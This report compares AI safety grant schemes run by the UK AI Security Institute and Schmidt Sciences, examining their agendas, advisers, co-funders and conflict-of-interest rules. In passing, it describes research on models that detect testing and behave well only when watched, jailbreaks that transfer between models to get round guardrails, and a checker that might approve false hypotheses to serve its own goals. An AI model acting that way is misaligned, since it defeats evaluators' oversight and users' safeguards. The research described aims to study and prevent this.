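The fourth proposal is for a better way to stop people from using a model to cause harm. It fits the Challenge Fund's work on safeguards. The Alignment Project is a poor match because AISI limited it to risks from misaligned systems, and a misused model could be doing exactly what its user asks. Schmidt Sciences is a better alternative because its first cohort included a project on tracing and removing harmful capabilities, and its 2026 agenda covers models under deliberate attack.

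### Where the schemes compete

The Systemic grants have the most distinctive agenda. A sociologist of work or a specialist in hospital procedures could lead a project funded by them, but would have trouble finding a suitable question in the Schmidt agenda.

The Alignment Project and the Schmidt programme overlap much more, especially on testing. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports an Alignment Project grant that will pay five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. If models can tell, they may behave well only during the test. One of Schmidt Sciences' inference-time projects seems, from its title, to address nearly the same problem. The title refers to "Hawthorne effects", the changes in people's behaviour when they know someone is watching.

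Economists and game theorists also have a choice of scheme. Schmidt Sciences compares misalignment to having an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. It asks how to design tests that still work when AI developers know more about their models than the evaluators do. Bergemann and Morris's methods would suit that question well. AISI's economics agenda and the 2026 multi-agent call draw on the same Cooperative AI Foundation report about risks from interacting systems.

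The Alignment Project closed to applications about eight months before Schmidt Sciences' main 2026 call, so an unsuccessful applicant to the first could revise the idea and try the second. The schemes compete more seriously for researchers' time, because anyone leading a two-year project for another funder would find it hard to promise the focus that Schmidt Sciences looks for in its upper tier. Some duplication is still worth funding. If two independent groups both found that models behave better when they are being tested, the finding would be much more convincing than a single result.

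## Advisers and funders who appear in more than one scheme

None of the Alignment Project's seven advisers appears to also advise the Schmidt programme. The links between the schemes are people and organisations with a different role in each, such as an adviser to one fund who holds a grant from the other. These links are on the public record, but none shows that anyone influenced an award.

### The advisers

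The Alignment Project's advisers come from several disciplines. Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University are theoretical computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, work on machine learning. Marcelo Mattar of New York University and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind study human thinking. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit best known for work on AI control.

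UK AISI lists Levine as "TBC" (to be confirmed) on the fund's website. The UK government named Levine without that note in February 2026, so the appointment is probably settled.

Nobody on the list is an economist, although economics is one of the fund's eleven research areas. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praised the project for seeking provable guarantees of alignment, an approach AISI's researchers also favour.

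The Schmidt programme's advisers are harder to identify. Granted AI's *AI Safety Fundamental Research*, an automated copy of the programme's web page, lists the job titles of four current advisory board members but not their names. Three of the titles match Schmidt Sciences' profiles *Percy Liang*, *Ajeya Cotra* and *JueYan Zhang*. Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford who works on testing language models. Cotra's profile describes her as a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, so the profile is at least partly out of date. Zhang manages the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors. The fourth adviser is a member of OpenAI's technical staff, whose name does not seem to be public.

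The copy includes the programme's 2026 research agenda but not the multi-agent agenda that followed in June, so the board was probably in place in the first half of 2026. It is unclear whether the board still exists or whether its members ever read proposals.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not name any individual advisers for the Challenge Fund or the Systemic grants. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* thanks UKRI and "multiple external researchers" for their advice on the Systemic scheme. Siân John chaired that scheme's expert panel and assessed applications, so she counts here as a reviewer, not an adviser.

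### Who pays for the Alignment Project

Sixteen organisations back the Alignment Project, including AISI itself. At the launch in July 2025, its partners were:

- public bodies: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research
- companies: Amazon Web Services and Anthropic
- philanthropic, research and investment organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund

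In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced six more: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, AISTOF, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

Only three contributions are public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the £12 million in new money and about a fifth of the £27 million total. The Canadian AI Safety Institute offered up to $1 million (a little over £500,000 if these are Canadian dollars) through CIFAR for research in Canada, according to CIFAR (2025). Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln Appointed to Expert Advisory Board* (2025) gives the same figure. CIFAR describes the credits as additional to the original £15 million.

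That leaves roughly £16 million to £21 million that the funders have not broken down, depending on whether the £27 million includes the credits. This sum includes Schmidt Sciences' share. When Schmidt Sciences joined, it said the coalition planned to spend up to $20 million but did not say how much of this would be its own money.

It is also unclear which funder paid for which project. The standard grant agreement that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published for the fund covers only projects the department pays for, and other funders may use their own agreements. Schmidt Sciences might therefore have chosen and paid for particular projects, or contributed to a shared budget.

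### The links

The table lists the people and organisations with a role in more than one scheme.

| Person or body | Role in AISI's schemes | Role in the Schmidt programme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Co-funder of the Alignment Project | Runs and funds it | Schmidt Sciences |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser to the Alignment Project; founder of LawZero, which won one of its grants | Grantee in the first cohort | AI Security Institute; Schmidt Sciences |
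| Zico Kolter | Adviser to the Alignment Project | Grantee in the first cohort | UK government; Schmidt Sciences |
| OpenAI | Co-funder of the Alignment Project | Gave grantees access to its models; a staff member was on the board | UK government; Schmidt Sciences; Granted AI |
| JueYan Zhang and AISTOF | AISTOF co-funds the Alignment Project | Zhang was on the board | UK government; Schmidt Sciences; Granted AI |
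| ARIA | Co-funder of the Alignment Project | Partner in the 2026 multi-agent call | UK government; Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | Employs Levine, an Alignment Project adviser | Partner in the 2026 multi-agent call | UK government; Google DeepMind |
| UKRI | Ran the assessment for the Systemic grants; co-funder of the Alignment Project | None found | AI Security Institute; UK government |

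The links vary a lot in importance. Levine's link is very weak, since Google DeepMind is a large employer and nothing suggests that Levine had any part in the multi-agent call. UKRI's is unsurprising, because it answers to the same government department as AISI. ARIA's is a little stronger, because it helped pay for the multi-agent call and Schmidt Sciences names a paper from ARIA's research programme on trust between AI agents as one of the call's three inspirations.

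### Yoshua Bengio and Scientist AI

Bengio has the most roles of any individual. Schmidt Sciences included him, as a researcher at Mila, in its first cohort in February 2025. In July 2025 he was among the advisers named at the Alignment Project's launch. In February 2026 AISI announced a grant to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, for a project called Scientist AI. Applications opened on the day of the launch, so LawZero must have applied while Bengio was an adviser.

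Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system that helps people understand the world without pursuing aims of its own. One of the two main parts described by the AI Security Institute keeps track of where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it. For example, if a forum post claims that a medicine is harmless, the system might record that somebody made the claim, not that it is true. This should also make the system less likely to pick up bad habits from the people whose writing it learns from.

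The other part splits reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should judge hypotheses without trying to influence what happens. A checker with goals might approve a false hypothesis because doing so advanced those goals. The approach depends on the written exchange reflecting what the components actually compute.

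Bengio's Schmidt grant seems to have been for an earlier stage of the same work. Schmidt Sciences lists its projects by title only, but one is about a guardrail for advanced models as a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI". Bengio used that phrase in the title of a 2024 essay on his website, so that project is almost certainly his. A guardrail checks what another AI system is about to say or do and can block it. The checker in the LawZero project does a similar job, but it checks hypotheses and is part of a larger system.

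The two grants therefore probably support one line of research at two institutions, which is normal in science and within the Alignment Project's rules. The AI Security Institute allowed applicants to have money from other funders if they declared it. Under the standard agreement, outside money counts as "duplicate funding" only if it is for the same purpose and the grantee has not told the department. There is no sign of duplicate funding here.

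AISI does not appear to have explained how it dealt with Bengio's position when it assessed LawZero's application. Its announcement of the grant says that he founded LawZero but not that he advises the fund. The government's press release on the same awards names him as an adviser but does not mention LawZero, so a reader would need both documents to see the connection. The advisers have no formal role in choosing projects, so he may have had no part in the assessment and no need to recuse himself, but AISI could have briefly said so.

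### Zico Kolter and OpenAI

Kolter's Schmidt grant is for research on adversarial transfer, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Adversarial transfer occurs when an input designed to make one model misbehave also works on another. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model that anyone can download, then use it against a company's private model. Kolter had already taken part in research, published in 2023, that got round the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard.

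Kolter is also on OpenAI's board. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, names him as chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. The public fund he advises gets a fifth of its money from OpenAI.

Kolter was an adviser in July 2025, nearly seven months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution, so there is no reason to think that the money bought him the position. His committee's job is to check the company's conduct, and knowing how a leading developer handles safety should make him a better adviser. But he also has a duty to OpenAI, and an adviser who helps to set research priorities could have to choose between research that would help the company and research that might expose weaknesses in its products.

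OpenAI is linked to the schemes in more ways than any other company. It made a grant to the Alignment Project, gave Schmidt's first grantees access to models they couldn't otherwise study, and had an employee on the board of Schmidt's programme. The board member is a more direct link to the programme's decisions, but how direct depends on what the board did, which is unclear.

### JueYan Zhang and AISTOF

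Zhang runs AISTOF, a funder that joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, and was an adviser to the Schmidt programme. He also recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work.

According to Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF had raised more than $10 million since September 2023 and paid out more than $7 million. Unless it has grown much larger since those figures were given, it can have provided only a modest part of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Zhang's knowledge of what several funders are doing may be more valuable than AISTOF's money. He could notice when two of them are about to fund nearly the same study, or when all of them have passed over a good one.

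### Rules on conflicts of interest

UKRI has the most detailed rules. Its *Declaration of interests* defines a conflict of interest as one where someone's judgement in one role is, could be or appears to be affected by another role or relationship. Assessors must declare any such interest. UKRI then decides how to respond, and may withhold the papers on an application from a panel member or ask them to leave the room during the discussion. The panel's secretary should record any withdrawal in the minutes.

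Under UKRI's rules, an assessor has a conflict if, for example, they belong to the same organisation as anyone named on the application, sit on its governing body, or receive more than £5,000 a year from it. An assessor also has a conflict if they supervised an applicant's doctorate in the past three years or wrote a letter supporting the application. UKRI discards a submitted review if a conflict later comes to light. These rules presumably applied to the Systemic grants, since two parts of UKRI ran the assessment.

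Under the same rules, anyone who helped prepare an application has a conflict of interest. AISI applies this principle in the Alignment Project by keeping research sponsors off the final panel.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published little else about how it handles conflicts of interest. It told applicants that it would consider conflicts from the first stage of review onwards, but it did not define a conflict, say who had to declare one, explain what would follow or mention the advisers. The standard grant agreement requires grantees to have procedures for managing bias and conflicts of interest, but it does not cover how the fund chooses them. AISI may well have stricter internal rules, as government departments usually do.

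Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have published any conflict-of-interest rules for its programme. As a private philanthropy, it has less obligation to publish them, but it is also a partner in a public fund, the Alignment Project. Under that fund's guidance for applicants, every funder can score applications by its own criteria. The guidance includes no requirement for funders to declare existing ties to applicants. Schmidt Sciences had supported Bengio's research before LawZero applied. If it scored LawZero's application, that earlier support could have given it useful knowledge, biased its judgement, or both.

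A public statement on recusal can be short. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board, he also had a post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation added a footnote saying that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Is the overlap a problem?

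Some overlap is unavoidable because few people can judge whether a proof about AI debate is both correct and useful, and most of them have received money from at least one of the main funders. A scheme that excluded everyone with such funding would have to rely on people who know less about the subject. UKRI accepts this and allows assessors to review applications from people they know in their field, provided they declare anything that would make them biased.

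Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examined grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health. Li found that reviewers were better informed about projects close to their own work but also more biased in favour of them, and that the gain from expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. This is an argument for using well-connected experts and managing their conflicts, though medical research has far more reviewers to choose from than AI safety does.

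Overlap also helps funders coordinate. Schmidt Sciences can learn through the coalition what AISI is paying for and use its own programme to fill the gaps. It can also keep funding good work when another funder's grant ends, which matters because many Alignment Project grants last two years or less.

The main drawback of sharing advisers is that funders may make the same mistakes. Suppose two funders each overlook three in ten good but unusual ideas. If they judge independently, both will miss only about one in eleven, but if they share the same tastes, they could both miss the same three in ten, and applying to the second funder will not help. The lack of a common adviser makes this less likely for AISI and Schmidt Sciences, but people on different boards can still think alike. AISI's open call was a good way to find unfamiliar ideas, but experts still had to recognise their merit.

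Repeated funding of the same people is a related worry. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. Their review scores were almost the same, but the winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years, partly because those who had missed out applied less often afterwards. Bengio and Kolter are a weak example of this effect, since both were well established long before either scheme existed. It is a bigger concern for younger researchers, for whom a Schmidt grant could provide "relevant research outputs" and contacts that strengthen the next application.

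AISI tests models made by companies that help fund the Alignment Project, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The money is for outside researchers, not AISI's testing teams, but AISI still has a reason to keep the companies happy if it wants them to contribute again. Researchers who hope for another grant might also be reluctant to publish results that embarrass a funder.

AI companies create much of the need for this research, so it seems fair that they should pay for some of it. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a fund led by a government body instead of spending it on its own staff or on academics of its choice. This should put more distance between the company and the researchers, as long as the company does not pick the projects. AISI could show how much distance there is by publishing which funder paid for each award and whether any company scored the applications.
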